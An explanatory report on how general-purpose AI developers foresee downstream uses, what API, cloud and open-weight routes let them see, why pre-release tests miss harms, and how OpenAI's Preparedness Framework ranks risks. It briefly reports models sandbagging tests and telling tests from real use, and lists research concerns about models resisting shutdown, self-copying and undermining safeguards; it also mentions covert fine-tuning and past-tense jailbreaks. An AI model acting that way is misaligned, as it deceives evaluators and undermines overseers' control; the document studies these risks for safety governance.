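# How general-purpose AI developers anticipate downstream uses and allocate safety research

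## General-purpose models and the companies between them and the user

A general-purpose AI model is one that a company trains on broad data, without a single task in mind, and that people can adapt to many tasks. Much of the literature calls it a foundation model. The models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are well-known examples. The same model can debug software, summarise a contract, make up a bedtime story and comment on a rash. The company releases it without knowing which of these uses will be most popular, or what uses people will find that nobody at the company thought of.

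General-purpose models get their generality from how they are trained. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this training with the way engineers build a task-specific system. Those engineers start from a task, gather examples labelled with the right answers (such as loan applications and whether each borrower repaid), and train the system to reproduce those answers. A language model starts from text alone and learns to fill in words hidden at random. As it improves, it forms an internal representation of language that is also useful for tasks it never trained on. Later training adjusts the model rather than starting over, so a second company can adapt it without knowing how the first company built it, and the first company doesn't need to know what the model will be used for.

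The *developer* is the company that trains the model. A *deployer* is an organisation that uses a model in a product or service, whether or not it trained the model, so OpenAI is both when it runs ChatGPT. A *downstream developer* modifies or builds on a model that another company trained. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) includes both fine-tuning, which is further training on a small dataset, and changes around the model, such as software that connects it to tools. If a start-up fine-tunes a model to make a symptom checker and a hospital buys the finished product, the start-up is a downstream developer and the hospital is only a deployer. There are many downstream developers, partly because fine-tuning typically costs less than one per cent of what the original training did. Microsoft's service for building on OpenAI's models grew from over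 1,000 client organisations in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of that year.

### How a model reaches people

The shortest route from a model to its user is the developer's own app. The developer sees almost everything that passes between the person and the model. It can also change almost everything, including the model, its standing instructions, the filters and the warnings on the screen. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company routinely keeps the inputs and outputs of its consumer plans. Even with its own app, a developer doesn't see what the person does after closing it.

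Companies that want a model inside their own product can pay for an API, an interface through which their software sends text to the developer's computers and receives the model's answer. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of these exchanges for up to 30 days to look for abuse. The developer has strong control because the model stays on its computers. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) points out that a developer can update or shut down every copy of a model that it hosts. But the developer sees only the text, not where it is being used. A request to sort symptoms by urgency could come from a student doing an exercise or from an emergency ward. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) grants that companies offering an API can monitor use and enforce rules, but concludes that "their view of actual downstream use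 cases remains narrow".

Customers can also negotiate limits on what the developer sees. OpenAI lets approved business customers keep their content out of its logs entirely, and those customers are then responsible for their own users' conduct. This arrangement, called zero data retention, protects medical and financial records, but it also hides patterns that appear only across many requests. Anthropic gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of one forbidden prompt, each of which may seem unremarkable on its own, in the hope that one gets through.

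How much a developer sees through its API depends partly on commercial considerations. In June 2026 Anthropic began to require 30 days of data retention for its most capable models. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* recounts that Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular and to carry real business risk. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reported that by September the company was backing away from the rule after business customers objected, and was promising a system that would eventually give them the privacy of zero retention. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI had meanwhile previewed a compromise in which automated checks look across related requests and OpenAI's staff receive only the category and severity of an alert.

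Cloud resale puts another company between the developer and the user. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to Claude, and Amazon does so by copying the model into accounts it runs. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, states that Anthropic and the other developers cannot access those accounts and so cannot read the prompts or answers. When Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Amazon's customers at first had to agree to share their data with Anthropic to use it. The security firm Securosis objected that neutrality had been the whole value of the service. Amazon has since changed the terms. Under its *Data retention* policy, AWS keeps Fable users' text for up to 30 days and may review it, because Anthropic makes human review a condition of access, but AWS passes nothing on to Anthropic.

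The developer can still have users' access cut off. Three days after that June launch, Anthropic asked Amazon to revoke all users' access to two models, citing a US export-control directive (InfoQ, 2026). *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (龙), a Chinese report on Anthropic's share prospectus, puts the share of the company's revenue that came through Amazon's and Google's clouds at 11% in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025. Revenue is only a rough guide to use, but a growing share of Anthropic's business evidently runs on computers whose logs it cannot read.

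A customer may also train the model further. If this happens on the developer's own machines, the developer holds the training files; OpenAI stores them until the customer deletes them. Holding the files offers only limited protection. Williams and colleagues describe one experiment in which researchers covertly fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's API until it acted on harmful instructions. In another, harmless datasets accidentally weakened a model's safety training, which means a downstream developer can break a safeguard without noticing. OpenAI customers can start no new training jobs after January 6, 2027, according to a notice reproduced in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, though models they have already tuned will run until OpenAI retires the underlying model.

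Some developers release a model's weights, the numbers set during training, and anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own machines. Tse and colleagues examine the consequences in a framework written jointly by Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that releases model weights. After release, the developer cannot monitor how people use the model, trace abuse to its source or withdraw the model. If it finds a flaw, the fix reaches only those who choose to install it, and a single copy without safeguards can spread to any number of users. The largest models need costly hardware and expertise to run, which keeps some abusers out, and outside researchers can examine open weights in ways that no API allows. Even so, Tse and colleagues conclude that developers should set stricter triggers for testing before release, because so few remedies remain afterwards.

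### Safety without an intended use

A drug company only has to show that its drug is acceptably safe for an indication, meaning a certain condition, in certain patients, at a certain dose. A crane has a rated load and a maximum wind speed. Engineers start from these limits, ask what could go wrong within them, judge how likely and how bad each failure would be, add controls, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes much the same process as the norm in safety engineering. One of the techniques that the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) proposes borrowing for AI is called "safety of the intended function".

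A general-purpose model has no intended function in that sense, so the routine fails at its first step. Wang and colleagues point out that evaluators lose three advantages they have with a task-specific system: knowing what to measure, knowing the range of inputs the system will receive, and having a test that a second team can repeat. Evaluators instead test broad capabilities such as reasoning, often with multiple-choice questions that frequently look little like the work people give the model. Even where the task is clear, how a deployer words its instructions or fine-tunes the model can change the result a great deal.

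Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, thinks the problem is more fundamental than testing. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) argues that safety is a property of a whole system (the model, the people, the procedures and the setting), not of the model alone. A reliable model is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. Pilots fly safely with fallible weather forecasts because they take new measurements and train for surprises, while an accurate face-recognition system can do great damage if someone uses it to persecute a minority. Dobbe calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron and suggests that simpler tools would work better in many safety-critical settings.

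The danger seems to depend on the setting in medical advice or hiring, where nobody can judge it without knowing who uses the model and who checks its output. This is less true of workable instructions for a biological weapon, which are dangerous in nearly any setting where a stranger can get them. Wang and colleagues generally want regulators to look at applications, but they accept rules aimed at the technology itself if the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, if rules about use are impractical, and if the benefits outweigh the costs. A developer can do a good deal about dangers that are present wherever the model is used, but it needs information that other companies have to address those that depend on the setting.

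Wang and colleagues also disagree with Dobbe about what developers can foresee. They hold that many final uses are hard or impossible for a developer to foresee. Dobbe answers, in effect, that developers lose this excuse once a malfunction has shown up in use, because they can then foresee the next one. Both views can be true of the same model at different times.

### Capability, use, hazard and harm

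Much confusion in this field comes from running four things together. Take a model that gives medical answers.

Its *capability* is what it can do: given a list of symptoms, it produces a likely diagnosis and some advice. Researchers can measure that with no patient in sight. A *use* is what somebody does with the capability, and there are many. A worried parent asks about a fever at night, a nurse checks a dose, an insurer drafts refusals. OpenAI has turned one use into a product, a space in ChatGPT for sharing medical records, the subject of CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?*

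A *hazard* is a "potential source of harm", in the definition that *Clear, Compelling Arguments* adopts. Here it might be an answer that tells a man with a heart attack to lie down and wait. Such answers are not rare in tests. Klaus and MacCarthy (2026), in *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them*, report on a study called NOHARM, which compared models' advice on 100 clinical cases with the judgement of 29 physicians. The advice had the potential for severe harm in 8.9% of instances for the best model and 24.5% for the worst. In another test, of five chatbots, a fifth of the answers were "highly problematic", according to Houston (2026), in *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?*

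*Harm* is the injury itself, such as the damage to the man's heart if he stays at home. The NOHARM percentages describe advice on test cases, not injuries. The number of people hurt also depends on how many ask such questions, how many follow the chatbot's advice and how often a doctor steps in. CBS News has also covered a possible case of harm, in which a man is suing OpenAI over what he alleges was bad medical advice.

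Distinguishing capability, error, hazard and harm changes what one concludes from evidence. Suppose a new model gives dangerous answers half as often as the old one, but three times as many people consult it because it is better. The number of dangerous answers rises by half, so total harm may well have grown even though the model is more capable and each answer is less hazardous. Even a correct answer about lethal doses is a hazard if the person asking means to poison someone, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* would class as malicious use. And a wrong answer that would cause harm elsewhere may cause none in a clinic where a doctor reads it first.

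### Who decides what

Tse and colleagues divide risk management into six stages: identifying risks, setting thresholds, analysing, evaluating, mitigating and governing. These stages describe the work inside one company reasonably well. When other companies operate between the model developer and the user, it helps to group the decisions by who makes them.

| Decision | Who takes it |
|---|---|
| Which uses to expect, and what could go wrong in them | The developer, before release |
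| Which risks come first, and how much risk is too much | The developer, within the limits of the law |
| Which release routes to offer, and with which safeguards | The developer; a cloud company sets its own terms for resale |
| What product to build, for whom, and with what human checks | The deployer or downstream developer |
| What records of use to keep, and who may read them | The developer, the cloud company and the business customer, by contract |
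| Whom to let test the model | The developer for a hosted model; for open weights, anyone with the hardware |
| Where to put research staff, computing power and money | The developer's management |

The rows are only loosely in order, because the developer should return to the first row with what it learns from real use. Most rows name the developer, but the companies in the fourth row have much of the information it would need to decide well, such as who the users are, what they do with an answer, and who checks it.

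Published papers show outsiders only part of a developer's safety work. That work also includes the staff who review flagged conversations, the classifiers that flag them and the review terms that Anthropic sets for Amazon, none of which has to result in a paper. OpenAI used a post on its own website, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), to describe its efforts to strengthen the monitoring and containment of models still in training. A count of papers can therefore show what a company chose to publish on a given harm, but the company may also have worked on harms it published nothing about.

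## Foreseeing uses and listing what could go wrong

Before it releases a model, a developer tries to foresee how people will use it and lists what could go wrong. Such a list can influence decisions for years. When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in 2019, it named several kinds of misuse it feared. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, infer that this list shaped the company's later rules about which GPT-3 applications to forbid. If a harm isn't on the list, the developer probably won't test for it or filter it until it turns up in use.

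### Why forecasts of use fail

Developers train a model on text and then test it to find out what it can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that they cannot always predict how a new model will behave, and some abilities are discovered only after release. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes elicitation, in which further training makes a model reliably do what it could already do occasionally, from creation, in which further training extends what the model can do.

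Testers can easily overlook abilities that a model already has but rarely shows without the right elicitation. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of fifty and testers try five times, they have about a 90% chance of seeing only failures. A customer who later finds the right prompt or training examples may get the model to solve the problem reliably. As a partial remedy, Barrett and colleagues advise developers to test after each increase in scale, because some abilities that seemed to appear suddenly in large models would have shown up in part in smaller ones if researchers had used different measures.

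People also raise a model's abilities by building software around it. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), stronger models wrote supporting software for weaker ones. The average score of GPT-5.4-mini rose from 0.488 to 0.750, and that of Gemini-3.5-flash from 0.761 to 0.871. Most of the gain seems to come from abilities that the models already had but used unreliably, such as keeping to an answer format. The added software could also make a strong model perform worse, because extra rules disrupted answers that were already right. A developer therefore has to test the model with the tools that people are likely to attach, because the effect varies too much to be covered by adding a fixed safety margin to its test scores.

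Those tools keep improving after the test. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that better tools, prompts and similar improvements add a threefold efficiency gain every year, though such estimates rest on a short history. Developers know about the problem, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's plan to test its models with the tools "that a particular threat actor might seek to leverage". But the reviewers gave the company only 25% for how it accounts for later improvements, and wanted more detail on reasoning models, which often get better when they use more computing power on an answer.

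Even a developer that knows exactly what its model can do may not foresee who will use it. *Uncertainty in Future Risks and Benefits*, part of a report on models with downloadable weights by the US telecommunications agency NTIA, gives deepfakes as an example. A developer may picture a foreign agent using faked video to disrupt an election, but the risk grows when school pupils everywhere can use the same technology to make fake videos of their classmates. NTIA concludes that technical testing cannot reveal the many ways people might use a model.

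The setting also affects which tests are worth running. CDT and Data & Society, two American non-profits that work on technology and society, made this point in their 2024 comments on draft US guidance. To test a model for a vague quality such as manipulativeness, researchers have to choose something they can measure. They might choose sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they already believe. Sycophancy is a sensible measure for a chatbot that people consult about politics, but researchers would learn very little from it about an app that sets reminders.

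Even a developer that has thought of the right users can miss rare harms in testing that then occur often in wide use. If a model does something harmful in a fraction *p* of conversations, the chance of seeing no case in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A test of 10,000 conversations therefore has a 99% chance of missing a behaviour that occurs once in a million conversations. If 100 million people then have ten conversations a week each, the behaviour occurs about 1,000 times a week. To be 95% confident from random testing that the rate is below one in a million, the developer would need about three million conversations without a single case, all of them representative of real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the number of people using general-purpose AI at almost a billion, so one-in-a-million events are worth worrying about.

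### The evaluation gap

Developers cannot rely on testing to make up for poor forecasts of how a model will be used. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, test results from before release do not reliably predict how useful or how risky a model will be afterwards, a problem it calls the "evaluation gap". Tests often overstate how well a model will do at real work, and they can also miss dangers.

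Part of the gap comes from tests that don't measure what their names suggest. A model can often answer a multiple-choice question correctly by using a shortcut that wouldn't help in practice. Models have also deliberately underperformed in some experiments, which researchers call sandbagging. They now distinguish tests from real use more often than they used to.

Accurate tests can still leave out what matters. In one study that the Report describes, researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a conspiracy theory or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models. A friendlier tone is just the sort of change a downstream developer might make. Another study followed medical use across more than 300,000 real interactions and found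 unsafe or ambiguous answers from models with strong benchmark scores. (The 300,000 is the number of interactions, not of bad answers.)

Finally, nobody can write a test for a failure they haven't imagined. Researchers got past some models' safety training just by putting a harmful request in the past tense. A developer could fix this weakness quickly if someone thought of it. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, published on the OECD's AI policy site, describes an emerging consensus that the gap needs closing promptly. Better tests would help with shortcuts and unrealistic questions, but less with uses that nobody foresaw.

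### Where to start a risk list

Someone listing a model's risks can start from a catalogue of known harms, the model's capabilities, or a description of how people will use it.

Consulting a catalogue is the quickest way to list what could go wrong. The security organisation OWASP publishes a top ten for language-model applications, IBM's AI Risk Atlas has dozens of entries, and the MIT AI Risk Repository has many more. A catalogue helps a team avoid overlooking problems that others have already found. But its compilers work from existing measurements and past incidents, so it covers new risks poorly. It also gives little help in deciding which risks matter for a particular use. A model's tendency to make things up matters a great deal when it summarises a legal contract, but may not matter at all when a novelist wants ideas.

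Developers can start from capabilities by asking what a model could help someone do, then testing whether it can. They can do this before they know who their customers are, and it suits harms that are dangerous in almost any setting, such as weapons instructions. However, a list made this way tends to favor what impresses technical experts. The draft US guidance that CDT and Data & Society commented on covered weapons, cyberattacks, deception and sexual imagery made without consent, but set aside bias, discrimination and false output. The two groups objected that the harms it covered can't be separated from those it set aside. Sexual deepfakes mostly target women, for example, so a team that ignores discrimination will misjudge who gets hurt and which protections would work. They recommended bringing in social scientists, public health experts and the groups likely to be targets. Whether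 someone misuses a model depends on their aims and resources as well as on what the model can do.

Descriptions of uses supply much of what the other two lack, including who is asking, who is affected and what happens to the answer. They can also reveal harms that require no unusual ability. But they leave out any use that nobody has described, and their writers usually have well-behaved customers in mind.

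In practice the three work best together, and the two procedures below combine them in different ways.

### IBM's questionnaires

In *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (2025), Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues at IBM Research try to connect the catalogues to actual uses. They first split an AI product into six parts, each of which can bring its own risks. The *use case* is the broad domain, such as hiring. The *use* is the particular problem, such as analysing videos of job interviews. The *context* covers who works with the model and where its output goes. The remaining parts are the training *data*, the *model* and the *prompt*, which includes both the user's text and the standing instructions. A company that puts the same model into a second product can reuse what it learned about the model and examine only the parts that have changed.

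The researchers then took five risks from IBM's AI Risk Atlas: false output, toxic output, prompt injection (text that tricks a model into ignoring its instructions), breaches of the model's terms of use, and personal information in data. A panel of five AI risk researchers, including one of the paper's authors, worked out how early in a project someone could tell whether each risk applied. The panel also listed 14 conditions under which the risks would apply, between one and five per risk. One was that a malicious user who can prompt the model may be able to force unexpected output.

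Next, the team turned each condition into plain questions and sorted them into three questionnaires. The first covers the use, and the project owner can fill it in without technical training. Once the company has chosen a model, a data scientist answers the second from the model's documentation. In the published example, the only question in the third is whether the model's terms permit this use.

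The paper's example is a chatbot that answers tourists' questions at a visitor centre. The owner says that people will type the input, that some might be malicious, and that they could see the replies. Because of these answers, prompt injection is flagged as a risk. For toxic output, the data scientist looks for evidence that the model's developer screened the training data for abusive content, removed what it found, and documented the work. The data scientist may answer "Not found in the documentation", and Piorkowski and colleagues would flag the risk in that case too, although they leave that decision to the company. A flag marks only a potential risk, so reviewers then read the owner's description of the problem and the users to decide whether the risk matters for this chatbot.

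The method is attractive because people with no background in AI risk can do the first step, but the evidence for it is thin. Piorkowski and colleagues show how it would work for a few risks but don't measure whether teams that use it find more risks than teams that don't. They deliberately leave out effects on jobs, communities and the environment, which don't belong to any one of the six parts. The wording of a question can also exclude some risks. The published question about malicious users covers only people outside the company, so it would not identify the risk of a dishonest employee.

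### The Berkeley profile

The profile by Barrett and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, is voluntary guidance for developers of large general-purpose models. It is designed to accompany the risk framework of the US standards agency NIST, and version 1.1 predates the final EU Code of Practice for these models. The profile covers far more than listing risks, but its steps for doing so are fairly clear.

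The developer first lists the reasonably foreseeable uses, misuses and abuses of the model, including any beyond its original purpose. It then considers the effects on individuals, vulnerable groups and society. For effects on rights, the profile attaches questions to several articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Under Article 12, on privacy, the developer considers how someone could use the system for surveillance. Answering these questions makes engineers think about people who will never use the product.

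After that, the developer describes each type of use, or at least the broad categories, and documents examples of uses that go beyond what the model knows. It also checks for features that could make harm severe or catastrophic, such as the ability to manipulate people or help build weapons. One such feature, which Barrett and colleagues call correlated failure, is specific to models that many companies share. A fault in a model underneath thousands of products can appear in all of them at once, whereas a fault in one hospital's own software harms only that hospital's patients.

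The developer keeps important risks on the list even if nobody can yet measure them. It reviews the list before each major decision to continue development or release, and again when testing reveals an unplanned ability.

This covers the misuse and social effects that IBM's questionnaires leave out, but it gives much less help with any particular product. Barrett and colleagues say that companies in a given industry will need further guidance. The results also depend heavily on what a team considers "foreseeable", and a team with little imagination could follow every step and still end up with a short list. Software that acts on its own needs further work too. PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026) describes the same centre's separate profile for AI agents, which is based on the view that approaches focused on the model don't adequately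 cover agents' risks.

### Red teaming and staged release

Both procedures rely on people thinking hard in advance. Red teaming adds people who try to make the model misbehave. They act as attackers or careless users and, unlike a fixed benchmark, can change their approach in response to what the model does. This helps them find rare behaviour. Random testing might need millions of conversations to find a one-in-a-million failure, whereas a skilled attacker can search for it directly. However, red teaming can show only that a failure is possible, not how often ordinary users will meet it.

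A red team that finds nothing hasn't shown that the risk is low. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the results depend on who is on the team, what instructions they get, how many rounds they have and which tools the model can use. Some researchers question whether red teaming gives repeatable results. CDT and Data & Society want developers to include experts in the harm at issue and to let them work in realistic settings. Programmers testing a model outside any app are unlikely to use it the way a frightened patient would use a health app.

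In a staged release, the developer starts with a small number of users and widens access as it learns. GPT-3, for example, began as a private test with a small user base. OpenAI had initially withheld the earlier GPT-2 because it feared malicious uses. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* attributes that decision to the company's older view that safety meant treating current systems with outsized caution. The company now prefers to learn from each system in use before building the next.

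Real users bring purposes that no planner thought of, so staged release is the most direct remedy for unforeseen settings. It does little to reveal rare failures, because a thousand early users with 20 conversations each have, as a group, only about a 2% chance of encountering a failure that occurs once in a million conversations. Early users may also be unusually enthusiastic or skilled, or may behave better than usual because the company chose them.

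Releasing the weights is the last stage of an open release, and it can't be undone. Barrett and colleagues therefore recommend that a developer offer hosted access first and release the weights only if no substantial harm emerges over a sufficient period. They want the longest wait for the most capable models, because their dangerous abilities may take time to discover. Waiting delays the developer by months in a competitive market, and outside researchers start looking for flaws later.

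### A forecast and its outcome, 2020 to 2022

Developers rarely publish their forecasts of misuse alongside what happened. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) is an exception. It predates ChatGPT and covers GPT-3 and the programming model Codex.

OpenAI had studied misuse since 2018 and worried most about influence operations, which are covert attempts by governments or other groups to sway opinion. When it opened its API in June 2020, it focused its rules and detection work on the risks it anticipated, such as misleading political content from GPT-3 and, later, malware from Codex. Over the next two years it caught hundreds of actors attempting a much wider range of misuse. The company hadn't foreseen some of this misuse, and had foreseen other kinds but expected them to be rarer. It gives two examples, spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist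 fantasies.

The forecast also led OpenAI to limit the length of GPT-3's output, because people in earlier influence operations had written long misleading texts by hand. A pilot study of longer output later showed that the limits had little effect on violations of OpenAI's rules. OpenAI came to believe that short posts that spread or boost misleading content could be the greater risk. The company also found that academic benchmarks often didn't reflect the problems it was seeing. Some were too narrow (covering only gender bias about occupations, for instance), some lumped everything together as "toxicity", and many used prompts unlike those people really write. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* described the evaluation gap four years later.

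The evidence doesn't quite support the conclusion that OpenAI simply feared the wrong things. The retrospective gives no breakdown of cases by type. OpenAI could count only the misuse it detected, and text from a competent influence operation is meant to look like ordinary writing. OpenAI had also kept a waiting list and reviewed customers' plans, which may have deterred some of the worst actors. And part of the forecast came true later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* stated that criminals and state-associated attackers were actively using general-purpose AI in their operations, while the use of AI for manipulation was documented but not yet widespread.

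OpenAI seems to have been better at naming serious dangers than at predicting what its staff would deal with in the first two years. It based its list on the models' most striking abilities, which were writing long, fluent text and working code, but spam needs only cheap, passable text. Anyone starting from a list of ordinary internet abuse would have put quack medicines near the top, though that is much easier to see in hindsight.

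### A homework helper for teenagers

Suppose a start-up wants to sell schools a homework helper for students aged 13 to 17, built on another company's hosted model. Students type a question or photograph a worksheet, and the tool explains the steps without giving the final answer. It sends teachers a weekly summary of what each student struggled with.

The project owner begins with the use questionnaire of Piorkowski and colleagues. The problem is that students get stuck in the evening with nobody to ask. The users are students and teachers, because the questionnaire's definition includes anyone who uses the output. The people affected include parents and any classmates a student mentions in an essay. The tool also plays a role in a larger process, since its weekly summary could influence a teacher's view of a student, which is more serious than one bad explanation of fractions. The input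 will contain handwriting, names and sometimes family or health troubles, so privacy is a concern before anyone has chosen a model.

The list of risks includes prompt injection, because students write the input and some will try to break the tool for fun, and false explanations, because students can see the output. It also includes toxic output, because the data scientist finds no record of how the model's developer screened its training data. Somebody also has to check whether the model's terms allow users under 18.

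These five risks are sensible, but a parent would quickly notice that the list is incomplete. The Berkeley steps help fill the gap. An obvious misuse is getting the tool to do the whole assignment. A foreseeable use outside the original purpose is a student writing to the tool at midnight about wanting to die, because it is open and answers politely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a test of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on prompts related to suicide. All three reliably refused the most dangerous "how-to" questions and answered the harmless factual ones, but they differed on the questions in between. The start-up shouldn't assume that the model it buys will respond well to a student in distress.

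Effects on individuals include changes in how they learn. The Report finds early evidence that reliance on AI tools can weaken critical thinking, and notes that children's early experiences with AI may shape their habits and skills. It also warns that models do worse in languages rare in their training data, which matters for students who ask for help in the language they speak at home. Starting from capabilities adds only one concern, though a serious one. The model may know far more chemistry than the syllabus requires.

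| What could go wrong | How it got on the list | What to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Students believe wrong explanations | Catalogue and use questions | Error rate on real homework, in the product's own friendly tone |
| The tool produces abusive language | Catalogue and model questions | How it responds to teenage slang and provocation |
| Students trick it into ignoring its rules | Catalogue and use questions | How long a group of motivated 15-year-olds needs |
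| Essays and photographs expose private details | Catalogue and use questions | Who stores them, for how long, and what teachers see |
| The model's terms exclude minors | Catalogue and terms question | The developer's current terms |
| The summary misleads a teacher about a student | Use description | How often teachers disagree with it after talking to the student |
| The tool does the assignment | Foreseeable misuse | How often students obtain a finished answer |
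| Students learn less | Effects on individuals | Results in tests taken without the tool |
| A student in distress gets a bad reply | Foreseeable use outside the purpose | Replies to ambiguous messages, judged by specialists in adolescent mental health |
| Some students get worse help | Effects on groups | Error rates by language |
| A chemistry question leads to dangerous instructions | Model's capabilities | The developer's test results, repeated inside the product |
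| Many schools teach the same mistake | Correlated failure | Whether teachers can report errors and who corrects them |

The developer of the underlying model could have written much of this table itself, because homework help is a common use. But it couldn't have known about the weekly summary, which is in the table only because someone described the product. The list also goes out of date when the product changes. If the start-up later lets the tool remember earlier conversations, the stored conversations will become a growing record of each student's private life, and a lonely student may begin to treat the tool as a friend.

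## Deciding which risks come first

The homework helper's table has twelve entries in no particular order. A start-up might work through all of them in a few weeks. The developer of the underlying model has a much longer list, and some entries require laboratory studies or months of work on safeguards. The developer has to decide which risks to test for at every release and which of those could hold a release back. It handles the rest with less work, such as by adding a rule to the terms of use or investigating after someone complains.

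OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), now in its second version, gives the criteria the company uses to decide which risks to prioritize. It is a frontier safety framework, a developer's published policy on which severe risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a set level.

### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI begins with a broad review of what its most advanced models might make possible. It uses its own research and, when it thinks this is appropriate, consults academics, independent experts, the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body), and the US government. If the review finds a real risk of severe harm, the company checks the risk against five criteria based partly on a similar framework from Meta.

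- **Plausible.** Someone can trace a causal path from the AI capability to a severe harm.
- **Measurable.** OpenAI can build or adopt tests whose results closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe.** The harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do economic damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars.
- **Net new.** Without advanced AI, nobody could bring about the same outcome with the tools of about 2021, at that scale, at that cost and with that kind of attacker.
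- **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People feel the harm at once, or it is bound to follow because no feasible remedy exists.

A risk must meet all five of OpenAI's criteria to make the list, and one that fails a single criterion is left off however strongly it meets the other four. Many risk managers instead multiply how likely a harm is by how bad it would be, which lets a terrible outcome make up for a low probability. OpenAI's rule has the benefit of keeping the list short. OpenAI says it set the bar high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers many lesser harms.

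The "net new" criterion includes harms that were already possible if AI makes them much cheaper to cause or puts them within reach of less skilled people. The fixed date matters because, if OpenAI compared each model only with the best product already on sale, every release might seem to add little risk. Over several releases, the models could become capable of helping a novice make a weapon without anyone recording a new risk.

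OpenAI considers rival products later, when it decides how strong its safeguards must be. If it confirms that another developer has released an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, it may relax its own requirements. It would have to announce the change, judge that the overall risk doesn't meaningfully rise, and stay more protective than the rival.

### What a place on the list brings

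OpenAI calls the capabilities that meet all five criteria Tracked Categories. The three categories are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which is a model's ability to speed up AI research, including research that improves the model itself. For each category, OpenAI's staff write a threat model that describes who or what could cause the harm, the steps involved, and what the AI contributes. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reviews and approves each threat model.

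The threat model leads to two thresholds. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches the High threshold if it gives people with basic technical training enough help to create a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can be connected to laboratory equipment and carry out the whole process of creating a biological threat without human intervention. OpenAI promises not to release a High model until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. For a Critical model, the promise also covers development, and OpenAI says it plans to halt further development until it has determined what safeguards would be adequate.

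Every model that OpenAI's framework covers goes through automated tests before release. The biology questions cover five stages of an attack, from the first idea to releasing the biological agent, and include laboratory troubleshooting. The Safety Advisory Group can then ask for slower and more expensive evidence, such as laboratory studies by outside experts. The group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

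OpenAI also ranks risks within a category. It considers biological threats potentially more severe than chemical ones, so it prioritizes biological tests and uses them to judge the whole category.

Below the Tracked Categories are five Research Categories, which OpenAI believes could contribute to severe harm but which don't yet meet the criteria. One covers nuclear and radiological weapons. The other four concern the model's own conduct:

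- carrying out a long series of harmful actions without human direction;
- copying itself and resisting shutdown;
- underperforming on tests (the sandbagging described earlier);
- undermining the safeguards placed on it.

Some of these need better threat models and tests. Others wouldn't cause harm directly but could weaken the protections that OpenAI relies on elsewhere.

For a Research Category, OpenAI promises to develop threat models and tests, and to publish summaries of its findings where feasible. It sets no High or Critical threshold, but some findings would still require action. For instance, if a model underperformed on purpose, testers would have to find a way to overcome this or assume a cautious upper estimate of its abilities.

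### Four harms and five criteria

The table applies the criteria to two kinds of weapon and two harms that come from conversation. OpenAI hasn't published an assessment for each criterion, and on persuasion it says only that the risks do not fit the criteria. The reasoning in the table is therefore the author's, except for the entry on measuring nuclear risk and the decisions in the last row, which are OpenAI's.

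| | Biological weapons | Nuclear weapons | Political persuasion | Emotional reliance on a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes. A model coaches a novice through making a known pathogen | Yes, but the attacker still needs fissile material | Yes for swaying voters, though mass death or ruin is many steps further on | Yes for one person, such as a lonely user who withdraws from friends |
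| Measurable | Largely. Tests cover knowledge and laboratory problems, but only approximate real work | Not fully, outside a classified setting | Partly. Experiments can detect changed opinions more easily than a changed election | Partly. Researchers can follow use and mood, but need time and a comparison group |
| Severe | Yes | Yes | Only by an indirect path, such as a war | Only if one adds up many separate cases |
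| Net new | Yes, if the novice would otherwise have needed an expert | Doubtful while materials are the main obstacle | Partly. Propaganda is old, but cheap personal conversation with millions is new | Probably. Companion chatbots existed in 2021 but were much less fluent |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Yes. Nobody can recall an outbreak | Yes | Usually neither, though an election result can stand for years | Usually neither, though a suicide is irreversible |
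| OpenAI's decision | Tracked Category | Research Category | Outside the framework | No category of its own |

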